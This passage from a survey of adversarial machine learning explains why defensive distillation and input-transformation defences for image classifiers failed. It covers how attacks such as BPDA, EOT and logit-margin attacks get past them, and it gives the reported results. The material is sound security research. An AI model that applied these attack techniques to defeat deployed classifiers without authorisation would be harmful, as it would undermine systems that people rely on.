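A larger problem is that step 4 returns the temperature to 1, which removes the factor 1/T from the deployed network. Papernot and colleagues offered only the intuition that the lower sensitivity is "encoded in the weights" during training and so survives the change. They said this needed further formal analysis.

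### The 2015 experiments

The team tested the defence on two nine-layer networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. For each network, they used the saliency-map attack, JSMA, to try to turn 100 test images into each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 targets per network. The attack could alter at most 112 features (single numbers in the image), which is 14% of the numbers in an MNIST digit but less than 4% of those in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The table gives the share of targets that the attack reached.

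| Training temperature | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

On MNIST, 0.45% is 4 targets out of 900. For CIFAR-10 at T = 20, the figures in the paper's text (a fall from 89.9% to 16.76%) differ slightly from those in its table, but the pattern is the same.

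Distillation at T = 1 gave little protection on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10, so learning from a teacher's probabilities was not enough without a high temperature. This comparison does not rule out a benefit from soft labels, because labels produced at T = 1 are less soft than those at T = 100.

Defensive distillation had little effect on clean accuracy. At temperature T = 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. At every temperature tested, it stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the original.

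Papernot and colleagues also measured the slopes on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the number of images with an average slope above 0.001 from 4,763 to 172, and raised the number with an average slope below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908. They took this as evidence that the distilled network computes a smoother function.

They also estimated robustness as the average share of features that an attacker has to alter. On MNIST this rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at T = 20, and on CIFAR-10 from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50. But they used JSMA to find the alterations, so the estimate would also rise if distillation only made JSMA worse at finding small ones.

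The team did not expect the defence to start an arms race, because they thought the existing attacks were close to optimal against any network and saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowledge of the defence.

### The faulty step

Training at a higher temperature changes the logits, which the argument from the Jacobian assumes are fixed. The loss depends only on the logits divided by T. If a network needs a logit gap of 5 to fit its labels at T = 1, it needs a gap of 500 to produce the same probabilities at T = 100, and training adjusts the weights until the gap is that large. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST, where the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

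Suppose an ordinary network classifies images as cat or dog, and brightening a certain pixel in an image of a cat raises the gap between the network's two logits at a rate of 1. In a distilled network whose logits are 100 times larger, brightening the same pixel raises the gap at a rate of 100.

| Network | Logit gap | Temperature | Probability of dog | Slope of cat's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
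| Ordinary | 5 | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| Distilled, during training | 500 | 100 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| Distilled, in use | 500 | 1 | about 10⁻²¹⁷ | about 10⁻²¹⁵ |

During training, the larger logits exactly cancel the factor 1/T, so the distilled network is as sensitive as the ordinary one. When the defender resets the temperature to 1, the logits stay large but are no longer divided by T. The probability of dog is now e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability and its slope to zero, a condition called saturation. An attack that uses the slope to choose its direction can no longer do so, but the network still labels the image a cat because cat still has the higher logit.

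Multiplying every logit by 100 does not move the boundary between the classes, which lies where the gap between their logits is zero. Any change that moves an image across the ordinary network's boundary therefore also moves it across the scaled network's. Scaling also makes the output less smooth. As the ordinary gap goes from 0.05 to −0.05, the scaled network switches from 99.3% confidence in cat to 99.3% confidence in dog. The output is almost flat everywhere else, which is why its average slope looks so small.

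A real distilled network is trained separately, so its decision boundaries will differ somewhat from those of an ordinary network. But larger logits are enough to explain the tiny slopes that Papernot and colleagues measured. Their software used 32-bit numbers, and a value below 10⁻⁴⁰ is close to the smallest that this format can store.

Saturation also inflates confidence scores, and Papernot and colleagues counted higher confidence as a benefit. On CIFAR-10, the network's average confidence over all test images, with each wrong answer counted as zero, rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Since accuracy at T = 20 was 81.39%, the network's confidence in correct answers must have averaged above 99%. The measure leaves out the network's confidence in its wrong answers. Larger logits raise confidence in both right and wrong answers, which makes calibration worse.

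### Breaking the defence

If the slopes vanish because the logits are too large, an attacker can make the logits smaller. Carlini and Wagner (2016) did this with a modified version of JSMA in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*.

They first had to deal with a second weakness in JSMA. Papernot and colleagues had run it on the softmax probabilities, where saturation stops it. JSMA can also use the logits, which do not saturate, but that version fails too because it treats all logit changes as equally important. Suppose that altering a pixel raises the target's logit from 10 to 20 and another class's from −40 to −20. The other class's probability is practically zero before and after, so the change helps the attacker. JSMA rejects the pixel because the other classes' logits have risen by more than the target's. Distillation worsens this problem by enlarging irrelevant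 differences between the logits.

Carlini and Wagner divided the distilled network's logits by T and computed the slopes of the resulting probabilities, which no longer vanished. They also replaced JSMA's product of slopes with a difference, which let the attack choose pixels one at a time without losing accuracy. Against a digit classifier distilled at T = 100, the attack reached its target for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, under 5% of the image. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. Still, there is no sign in these results that distillation made the network harder to attack.

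In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner used the attack based on the logit margin, which bypasses the softmax and so avoids saturation. It succeeded on 100% of images under all three norms, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, against networks distilled at T = 100. The table gives the average change the attack needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
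|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This fits the MNIST results, where the L2 change needed to fool the network rose by 25%. On CIFAR-10 it rose by about 80%, to 0.60, a real difference in relative terms. But a change of 0.60 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values is about 0.011 each, less than three of the 255 brightness steps, so the altered photographs still look like the originals.

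They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each one with both JSMA and the new L2 attack. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, just as Papernot and colleagues had reported. With the L2 attack, the temperature had no visible effect on the size of the change required (the correlation was −0.05). The 2015 results were therefore reproducible, but they reflected JSMA's weakness against networks with large logits rather than a gain in robustness.

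A transfer attack builds its adversarial examples on an ordinary network, so it does not need the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner varied κ, the margin by which the wrong class must win on the first network. Between two ordinary digit classifiers, nearly all the examples transferred once κ reached about 20. When the second network was distilled, κ had to be raised to 40, and then all the examples transferred. Distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it, and the attacker did not need to know the temperature or even that the network was distilled.

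### The puzzle of the fast gradient sign method

The defence held up better against FGSM, the single-step attack. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, used FGSM to attack all 10,000 MNIST test digits at ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of the digits against an ordinary network, but on less than 1.5% against one distilled at T = 100.

Saturation explains why FGSM fails against the deployed network. The gradient is zero, so its sign is also zero and the attack leaves the input unchanged. But Carlini and Wagner reported that the defence still works against FGSM when the attacker divides the logits by T, a change that had made JSMA effective again, and said they could not explain why.

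Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found part of the answer in the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks. Ordinary FGSM raises the loss on the correct class, while a targeted version lowers the loss on a chosen wrong class. At T = 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is

- Fᵢ − 1 for the class whose loss the attacker computes, and
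- Fᵢ for every other class.

A saturated network gives cat a probability of 1 and dog a probability of 0. If the attacker computes the loss for cat, the slopes are 1 − 1 = 0 for cat and 0 for dog, so there is no direction to follow. If the attacker computes the loss for dog, the slopes are 0 − 1 = −1 for dog and 1 for cat, the largest possible magnitudes. The targeted version therefore gets a usable direction from the distilled network without any change to the logits. Katzir and Elovici found that this simple attack gets past the defence, so an attacker does not need a method as sophisticated as Carlini-Wagner.

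They describe defensive distillation as highly effective against untargeted attacks. This holds only for attacks that follow the loss on the correct class, since the transferred examples do not use the distilled network's gradient at all. Their explanation is also incomplete. It implies that untargeted FGSM should work again once the logits are divided by T, because the division also restores the gradient of the loss on the correct class.

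Katzir and Elovici reach the much broader conclusion that a defence can block targeted attacks only by making the network unable to learn, because these attacks use the same gradients that train it. This follows if the defence works by removing the gradient. But a defence can also keep the gradient and move the class boundaries further from the images, so that the attacker has to make a larger change. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to withstand attacks is an example.

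### The extended version

Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defence's inventors, accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that it had failed. They attributed the failure to the transfer of adversarial examples between models and to gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients an attack needs without reducing the model's errors. Their new version still trains a second network on labels from the first, but it keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and gets its soft labels in a different way.

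It begins by measuring how uncertain the first network is about each training image. The defender runs the network on the image 20 times, using dropout to switch off a random selection of its units each time. The variance of the logits across these runs, σ(x), measures the network's uncertainty.

The second network has one additional class for outliers, inputs unlike the training data. Its training labels are

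- α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ for the outlier class,
- 1 − α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ for the correct class, and
- 0 for all the others,

where σₘₐₓ is the largest uncertainty found in the training set and α is a setting that the team fixed at 0.9. An image with a third of the maximum uncertainty gets a label of 0.7 for its correct class and 0.3 for "outlier". The hope is that the second network will learn to classify adversarial examples as outliers. The team also added a term to the training loss, based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong one, to deal with very small perturbations.

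They tested this version only on MNIST. Clean accuracy was 97.28%, against 98.41% for the same network without the defence, so the number of errors rose by about 70%. The defence counts as successful if the network classifies an attacked image correctly or flags it as an outlier. Against an undefended network, FGSM succeeded 90.8% of the time, JSMA 92.2%, and an optimisation attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner 96.0%. The defence succeeded on a large share of the FGSM and JSMA images as long as the L2 size of the change was below 4.

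The defence was weaker against the optimisation attack, which still succeeded when the attacker set κ between 2 and 2.5. Attackers can choose κ freely, so even a narrow range is a serious weakness. Examples transferred from other networks did about as well as direct attacks, which Papernot and McDaniel took as evidence against gradient masking. They called the evaluation preliminary.

### Later tests of the original defence

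The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), provides an independent check on defensive distillation because it uses only the predicted label, so saturated probabilities do not affect it. On MNIST, the perturbations it found measured 0.0036 on the paper's scale for an ordinary network and 0.0042 for a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, they measured 0.0000056 and 0.000013. Distillation therefore increased the perturbation size slightly on MNIST and proportionally more on CIFAR-10, where the perturbations remained tiny. FGSM failed on both distilled networks. These results agree with those of Carlini and Wagner.

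*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) added a faster white-box attack and a black-box attack that needs only the distilled network's output probabilities. The defence has not done well outside image classification either. In *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022) describe a study in which distillation made little or no difference to the robustness of networks that process text. This may be because attacks on text use the gradient only to identify the important words and do not add it to the input.

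The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers defensive distillation insufficient on its own but still recommends combining it with other methods, such as adversarial training and attack detection. Papernot and McDaniel had also suggested adding adversarial training to their extended version of distillation. The experiments above did not test such combinations, but they give little reason to expect that the original version would add much.

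## Transforming the input before classification

Unlike defensive distillation, which changes the network, some defences change only the image before the network classifies it. If f is the classifier and g is the transformation, the defended system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). The defender wants g to remove the perturbation δ and keep the content, so that f gives the correct label for both g(x) and g(x + δ). JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail that people barely notice, and adversarial perturbations are also detail of this kind.

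Such a defence is easy to install because the same g can go in front of any classifier and the defender does not have to predict the attack. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet. They wanted a g that removes perturbations, keeps enough information to classify the image correctly, and still works when the attacker knows about the defence. They argued for this last property but did not test it.

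### From cropping to quilting

Cropping and rescaling an image shifts and stretches the perturbation δ without removing it. An attacker computes δ for particular pixel positions, so it then loses much of its effect. Guo and colleagues cut 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from each 224 by 224 image, enlarged each square to full size and averaged the network's predictions.

Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, which removes many small changes. Guo and colleagues used 3 bits, which gives 2³ = 8 levels: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1.

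JPEG compression also works by rounding, but it rounds the weights of patterns instead of pixel values. As Zhang and Gao (2021) describe in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, it converts the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and splits each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then writes each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, ranging from a flat patch to a fine chequerboard, and rounds each weight to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are larger for the finer patterns because people are less sensitive to those patterns. Guo and colleagues used a quality setting of 75 out of 100.

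Zhang and Gao calculated that changing every pixel by up to ε can shift a weight by up to 8ε, so they chose a step of 16ε for the patterns that matter most to the classifier. Rounding to the nearest multiple of the step then removes the whole shift if the weight began exactly on a multiple, but even a tiny shift can change the result if the weight began halfway between two multiples. Larger steps make this rarer but remove more of the picture, and Zhang and Gao note that standard JPEG compression strong enough to stop attacks causes many errors on clean images.

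Total variance minimisation discards part of the picture and rebuilds it as smoothly as possible. Guo and colleagues dropped each pixel with a probability of 0.5, then looked for the image z that minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z).

M is 1 for every pixel kept and 0 for every pixel dropped, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the first term measures how much z differs from the kept pixels. TV(z), the total variation, sums the L2 differences between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns in each colour channel. The weight λ was 0.03.

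A strip of four pixels that should be uniform grey might have a faint ripple, with values 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.50. Its total variation is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.08. Flattening the strip to 0.50 reduces the total variation to zero and changes no pixel by more than 0.02. A strip with a real edge, with values 0.20, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.80, has a total variation of 0.60, but flattening it to 0.50 would change every pixel by 0.30, which the first term penalises heavily. The method therefore tends to remove ripples and keep edges.

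Image quilting replaces the whole picture with patches from a collection of a million, each 5 by 5 pixels, taken from clean training images. For each position in the incoming picture, the method finds the ten patches that most resemble what is there, picks one at random (or, in some experiments, uses the closest) and joins it to its neighbours along the least visible seam. The result contains none of the attacker's pixels, but those pixels still determine which patches the method selects.

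Xie and colleagues (2018) relied on randomness alone. Their defence enlarges a 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position in a black 331 by 331 frame (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*). An image of r by r pixels can go in (332 − r)² positions, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defence came second in a robustness competition at NeurIPS 2017.

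Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used simple transformations to detect attacks rather than undo them. Their method, feature squeezing, classifies the image before and after applying g and raises an alarm if the two predictions differ too much. For example, a clean photograph of a cat might get a cat probability of 0.95 before the transformation and 0.93 after it, while an adversarial version might get 0.05 before and 0.80 after, because g has removed part of the perturbation. A threshold of 0.3 on the difference would separate the two. An attacker who knows about the comparison can still look for a perturbation that evades it, but that perturbation has to cause the same error both times, which further constrains the search.

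### Results against an attacker who did not know

Guo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with FGSM, iterated FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. They measured each perturbation by its L2 norm divided by that of the image, so a value of 0.06 means the perturbation's norm is 6% of the image's.

In the grey-box test, the attacker had the architecture and all the weights of the network f but did not know that the system would transform the image with g. The attacker computed each adversarial example against f alone, and the team then passed the finished image through g.

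The network classified 76% of clean images correctly, which was the upper limit for the defences. Without a transformation, FGSM succeeded on 80–90% of images and the other attacks on nearly all of them. The network classified 40–60% of the attacked images correctly after cropping and rescaling, and 30–40% after total variance minimisation or quilting. Cropping had an advantage because the network's training had included randomly cropped images but none of the other transformations. With quilting, accuracy hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, but accuracy on clean images was severely reduced.

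The team then trained new networks on transformed images and tested them on the adversarial examples made for the original network. This was a black-box test, since the attacker did not know the new networks' weights or the transformation. Quilting stopped 80–90% of attacks, even for perturbations with a normalised size of nearly 0.08. The best combination applied cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting to images before a different network, Inception-v4, classified them. This combination classified 75.1% of clean images and 70–72% of attacked ones correctly.

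In the last test, the attacker had access to the retrained networks but still not to g. The table shows the share of images classified correctly at a normalised perturbation size of 0.06, alongside results for a network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on FGSM examples from several networks.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variance minimisation | Quilting | Trained on FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
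| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterated FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The transformations appear far more effective than the rival network against every attack except FGSM. But the attacker knew everything about the rival network and only part of the transformed system, which gave the transformations an advantage, as Guo and colleagues acknowledged.

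They argued that their two best defences would also be hard for a fully informed attacker to defeat. Total variance minimisation and quilting both involve operations that are difficult to differentiate, so the attacker cannot easily compute a gradient through the transformation g. Both are also random, so a perturbation must work for a range of possible transformed images. They left designing attacks on the transformations to future work.

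### Following the gradient through the transformation

Athalye and colleagues developed those attacks within months. They argued that these properties hide the gradient from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. They called this effect obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that the designer builds into the defence.

If g rounds pixel values, for example, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the slope of g is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps between levels. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(g(x)) includes the slope of g as a factor, so it is also zero almost everywhere.

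The team's answer was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A useful g must produce an image that looks like the original, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker therefore pretends, only when computing the gradient, that g is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Apply the real g to the current image and run the classifier on the result, as the defended system would.
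2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the transformed image g(x).
3. Use that gradient to change the original image x, as if g had left every pixel alone.
4. Clip the change to the budget and start again.

The attacker replaces the gradient of f(g(x)) at x with the gradient of f at the point g(x). If the identity is too crude an approximation of g, the attacker can use any differentiable function that resembles g on the backward pass. The forward pass must still use the real g. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both passes against other defences, the attack worked much less well or not at all. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because every gradient is slightly wrong.

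The 3-bit quantiser, g(x) = round(7x)/7, shows why such a rough substitute can succeed. For a pixel at 0.48, 7 × 0.48 = 3.36, which rounds to 3, so the pixel becomes 3/7, or 0.429. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) can raise the pixel to 0.511. Then 7 × 0.511 = 3.58, which rounds to 4, so the pixel becomes 4/7, or 0.571. For this pixel, the defence has enlarged the perturbation from 0.031 to 0.143, a factor of about four and a half.

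The defence works as intended for a pixel at 0.43. If the attacker raises the pixel to 0.461, it still rounds to 0.429, and the change disappears. But if pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising all of them by 8/255 moves about 22% of them up one level and leaves the rest where they were. The average change is 22% of 0.143, which is again 0.031. A linear classifier that adds up thousands of pixels would therefore receive about the same total shift as it would without the quantiser. On average over many pixels, the quantiser behaves like the identity function that the attacker put in its place.

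Attacking a defense that uses random transformations requires a different technique, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker does not know which transformation the system will choose but knows the possible transformations and their probabilities. At each step, the attacker samples several transformations t, computes the gradient of f(t(x)) for each, and uses the average gradient to update x. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients.

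Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss with an average slope of 0.2, but the slope varies between draws along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, and the sign is then right about 98% of the time. The randomness makes each step take more computation, but the attacker can still find the direction.

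Athalye and colleagues tested their attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random wrong label as the target. They used EOT against cropping, BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both together against total variance minimisation and quilting. At a normalised L2 size of 0.01, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered, the strongest of the five had kept an accuracy of over 60%. The new attack reduced it to 0% and produced the chosen label every time. (The paper also expresses this budget as a root-mean-square change per pixel, as 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Only the smaller figure can be right, because no pixel exceeds 1, so 1% of the image's length is at most 0.01 per pixel.)

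Xie and colleagues tested their own defence against an attacker who averaged over a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns. Accuracy fell to 32.8% on the images that the network had originally classified correctly. They considered a stronger attack over many more patterns but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack had adapted to its fixed set of patterns. When they drew new patterns at each step, accuracy fell to 0% within an L∞ budget of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, so luck in the random draw does not explain the result.

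The team examined these two defences along with seven others from the same conference, and most of the others also relied on obfuscated gradients. Combining several transformations does not help much either. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested groups of networks in which each network uses a different transformation, and attacks designed for these groups showed that they lacked the expected robustness.

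### Moving the transformed image further away

BPDA with the identity function depends on g(x) being close to x. Some defenders therefore concluded that g should change the image substantially, in a way the classifier has been trained to handle.

Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, chose a transformation g that adds adversarial noise. Before classifying an image, their system alters it with 13 steps of a PGD-like attack on a second, smaller network, changing each pixel by up to 0.2. This limit is more than six times that of a typical attacker, and the noise is plainly visible. The main classifier trains on images transformed the same way. The transformation starts from a random point and uses operations without useful gradients, so its overall gradient is difficult to approximate.

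On CIFAR-10 the system's clean accuracy was 82.9%. Within an L∞ budget of 0.031, its accuracy was 80.2% under the strongest variant of BPDA and 78.1% under the strongest attack overall, compared with 42.7% for a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. Xiao and Zheng also varied the second network. When it was untrained, the average transformed image stayed within 0.005 of the original, and BPDA reduced accuracy to 30.6%. When it was trained on adversarial examples, the distance was 0.272 and accuracy stayed at 80.5%. This supports their view that the identity is a poor substitute when g changes the image a lot, but it doesn't rule out a better substitute.

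There are reasons to doubt the 78.1%. It comes from a black-box transfer attack, which succeeded more often than the white-box attacks even though its attacker had less information. Athalye and colleagues list this as a symptom of obfuscated gradients. Only the inventors of the defence carried out these tests. The figure is also higher than the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reported as a record five years later at nearly the same budget.

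Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, specified that g should preserve the network's predictions, move the image far from the original, be random and have no usable derivative. Their main defence applies modified JPEG compression, then randomly stretches and squeezes the image along a grid. On their scale, this changed the image by 0.194, compared with 0.034 for total variance minimisation, while the network still classified 95% of clean test images correctly.

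They tested it on 100 ImageNet images with randomly chosen target labels and a root-mean-square budget of 0.05 per pixel. BPDA and EOT together reached the target for 7% of the images, and the network still classified 58% correctly. They then tried a cruder attack, which ignores the compression, uses EOT against the random stretching and continues until the result happens to survive the full defence. This attack succeeded on 40% of images after 50 rounds and 90% after 10,000, when accuracy was down to 8%.

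Qiu and colleagues called the attack impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours on a machine with four graphics cards. With the compression applied three times, it failed to reach even 50% in that many rounds. But this only measures how much computation the attack needs, and Athalye and colleagues had already objected that taking longer to attack does not make a defence more robust. The recipe also assumes that the attacker will substitute the identity for the whole of g. An attacker could instead substitute it only for the compression and use the actual gradient of the stretching, which is easy to compute once the random choice is fixed because stretching an image along a grid mostly moves pixels around.

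### Barrage of Random Transforms

Tests of another defence, the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), show how much this mixed approach can matter. BaRT, proposed by Raff and colleagues (2019), takes randomness much further than resizing and padding. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), it draws on ten groups of transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and changes of colour. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the system picks k of its n transformations, gives each one random settings and applies them in random order, which allows n!/(n − k)! sequences. Applying 5 of 30 transformations would allow about 17 million sequences, even before counting the random settings.

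Raff and colleagues did test their defence against an attacker who knew about it and combined BPDA with EOT. They reported robust accuracy 24 times higher than that of earlier defences. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) suspected this attack was too weak. The original code and weights were not public, so they built their own version with advice from the defence's inventors and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at an L∞ budget of 16/255.

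Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation in the backward pass. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this with treating each transformation as the identity, and with using the exact gradient where one exists and the imitation elsewhere. They also tested a version of BaRT with only differentiable transformations. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

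| Gradient the attacker used | Full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation network | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradient | – | 26.1% |
| Exact where possible, imitation elsewhere | 25.2% | – |

The imitation networks did worse than the identity function, which is not trained to imitate anything. One explanation is that each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks could not imitate a crop, which may move a pixel much further across a 224 by 224 image. Errors also build up when an attack passes through several imitations in a row. The original evaluation therefore overestimated the robustness, even though it was adaptive.

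Sitawarin and colleagues then tested whether better settings could make the idea work. They assembled 33 differentiable transformations and searched automatically for the settings that gave the highest accuracy under attack. On Imagenette, the tuned defence had a clean accuracy of 89.0%. The usual EOT attack reduced this to 70.8%, while AutoAttack combined with EOT reduced it only to 85.5%. AutoAttack normally stops working on an image after the first error, but a random defence may label the same image correctly on the next draw.

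The team's own attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%. Standard EOT computes a separate loss for each random draw and averages the gradients, which vary widely. The new attack first averages the logits over the draws, then increases the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcuts between layers, and it combines each step with earlier ones so that random errors cancel out. All of these changes contributed. Without combining steps, accuracy stayed at 51%, and with that change alone it fell only to 23%. The attack kept improving for more than a thousand steps.

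The tuned defence provided some protection on CIFAR-10, where it kept an accuracy of 29.9% at 8/255. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) rates BaRT more favourably, as one of the few defences to hold up, citing 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a tailored white-box attack. But in the tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, a network trained on adversarial examples, without any random transformations, kept 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 37.1% on Imagenette.

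### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan revived several of these ideas in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Their system shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds random noise to each copy, enlarges the copies and gives them all to one network. The network makes a prediction at several of its layers as well as at the end, and a rule called CrossMax combines the predictions.

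CrossMax prevents one corrupted layer from deciding the outcome. It shifts each layer's logits so that the highest is zero, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the layers is zero, and finally takes the k-th highest score for each class. Suppose three layers give (cat, dog) logits of (5, 0), (4, 3) and (0, 9), and an attack has corrupted the last one. Averaging gives 3 for cat and 4 for dog, so it would choose dog. After CrossMax's first shift, the scores are (0, −5), (0, −1) and (−9, 0). The second shift changes nothing because each class's highest score is already zero. With k = 2, cat scores 0 and dog scores −1, so CrossMax chooses cat.

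The inventors reported that, without training on adversarial examples, the system reached a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. They also found that attacks on the system look meaningful to people. When they started with a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a class, the result had recognisable features of that class. This suggested that the gradients were useful and that the network relied on the same features as people do.

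In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. The table shows how accuracy fell as they added to the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
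| + computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a simple average improved the CIFAR-10 attack the most, because CrossMax had been masking the gradient. The perturbation was computed on this modified copy and then transferred to the real system. Taking the better of two attacks for each image reduced accuracy slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%. Although robust networks often have meaningful-looking gradients, this system had them without being robust.

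In the first version of this evaluation, the attack ran in several stages, and each stage mistakenly measured its 8/255 budget from the previous stage's result instead of the original image. Fort discovered the error and reported in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) that the perturbations could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit and enough to turn any image plain grey. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, in which Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and checked them with a separate program.

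Fort maintains that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" against correctly bounded attacks. The corrected results of 11% and 14% are consistent with this in that they are above zero, but they are far below the original claims. Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger models that combine the defence with training on adversarial examples, because the inventors had not released them.

### When a transformation still helps

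All of this is consistent with Guo and colleagues' measurements. An attacker who computes a perturbation for the bare network, without knowing that the system will crop or quilt the image first, will often fail. This can matter in practice, since someone who downloads ready-made adversarial examples or uses a standard attack program may never adapt them to the target. A transformation also takes the defender little effort and can make an attack slower. The search against Qiu and colleagues' defence, for example, took 20 hours.

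The protection lasts only while the attacker is unaware of the transformation or unwilling to spend the computing time. The designer of a public system can rarely count on either, and the identity substitution is simple enough for an attacker to try on the mere suspicion of a transformation. Quilting with a secret collection of patches is a possible exception. Athalye and colleagues note, after corresponding with its inventors, that the defence may be stronger if the attacker does not know the exact quilting process. The collection would then work somewhat like a key, which the defender could replace if it leaked. An attacker could still assemble a similar collection and use it to compute a perturbation that might transfer.

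Transforming the input can also reduce accuracy on clean images. The retrained networks in Guo and colleagues' last test classified 65–70% of them correctly, compared with 76% for the original ResNet-50. Fixed transformations such as rounding or smoothing remove faint detail even when it is relevant, which is a particular risk in medical scans. A generative model could in principle separate the perturbation from the content more accurately, because it has learned what natural images look like.

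## How a defence should be tested

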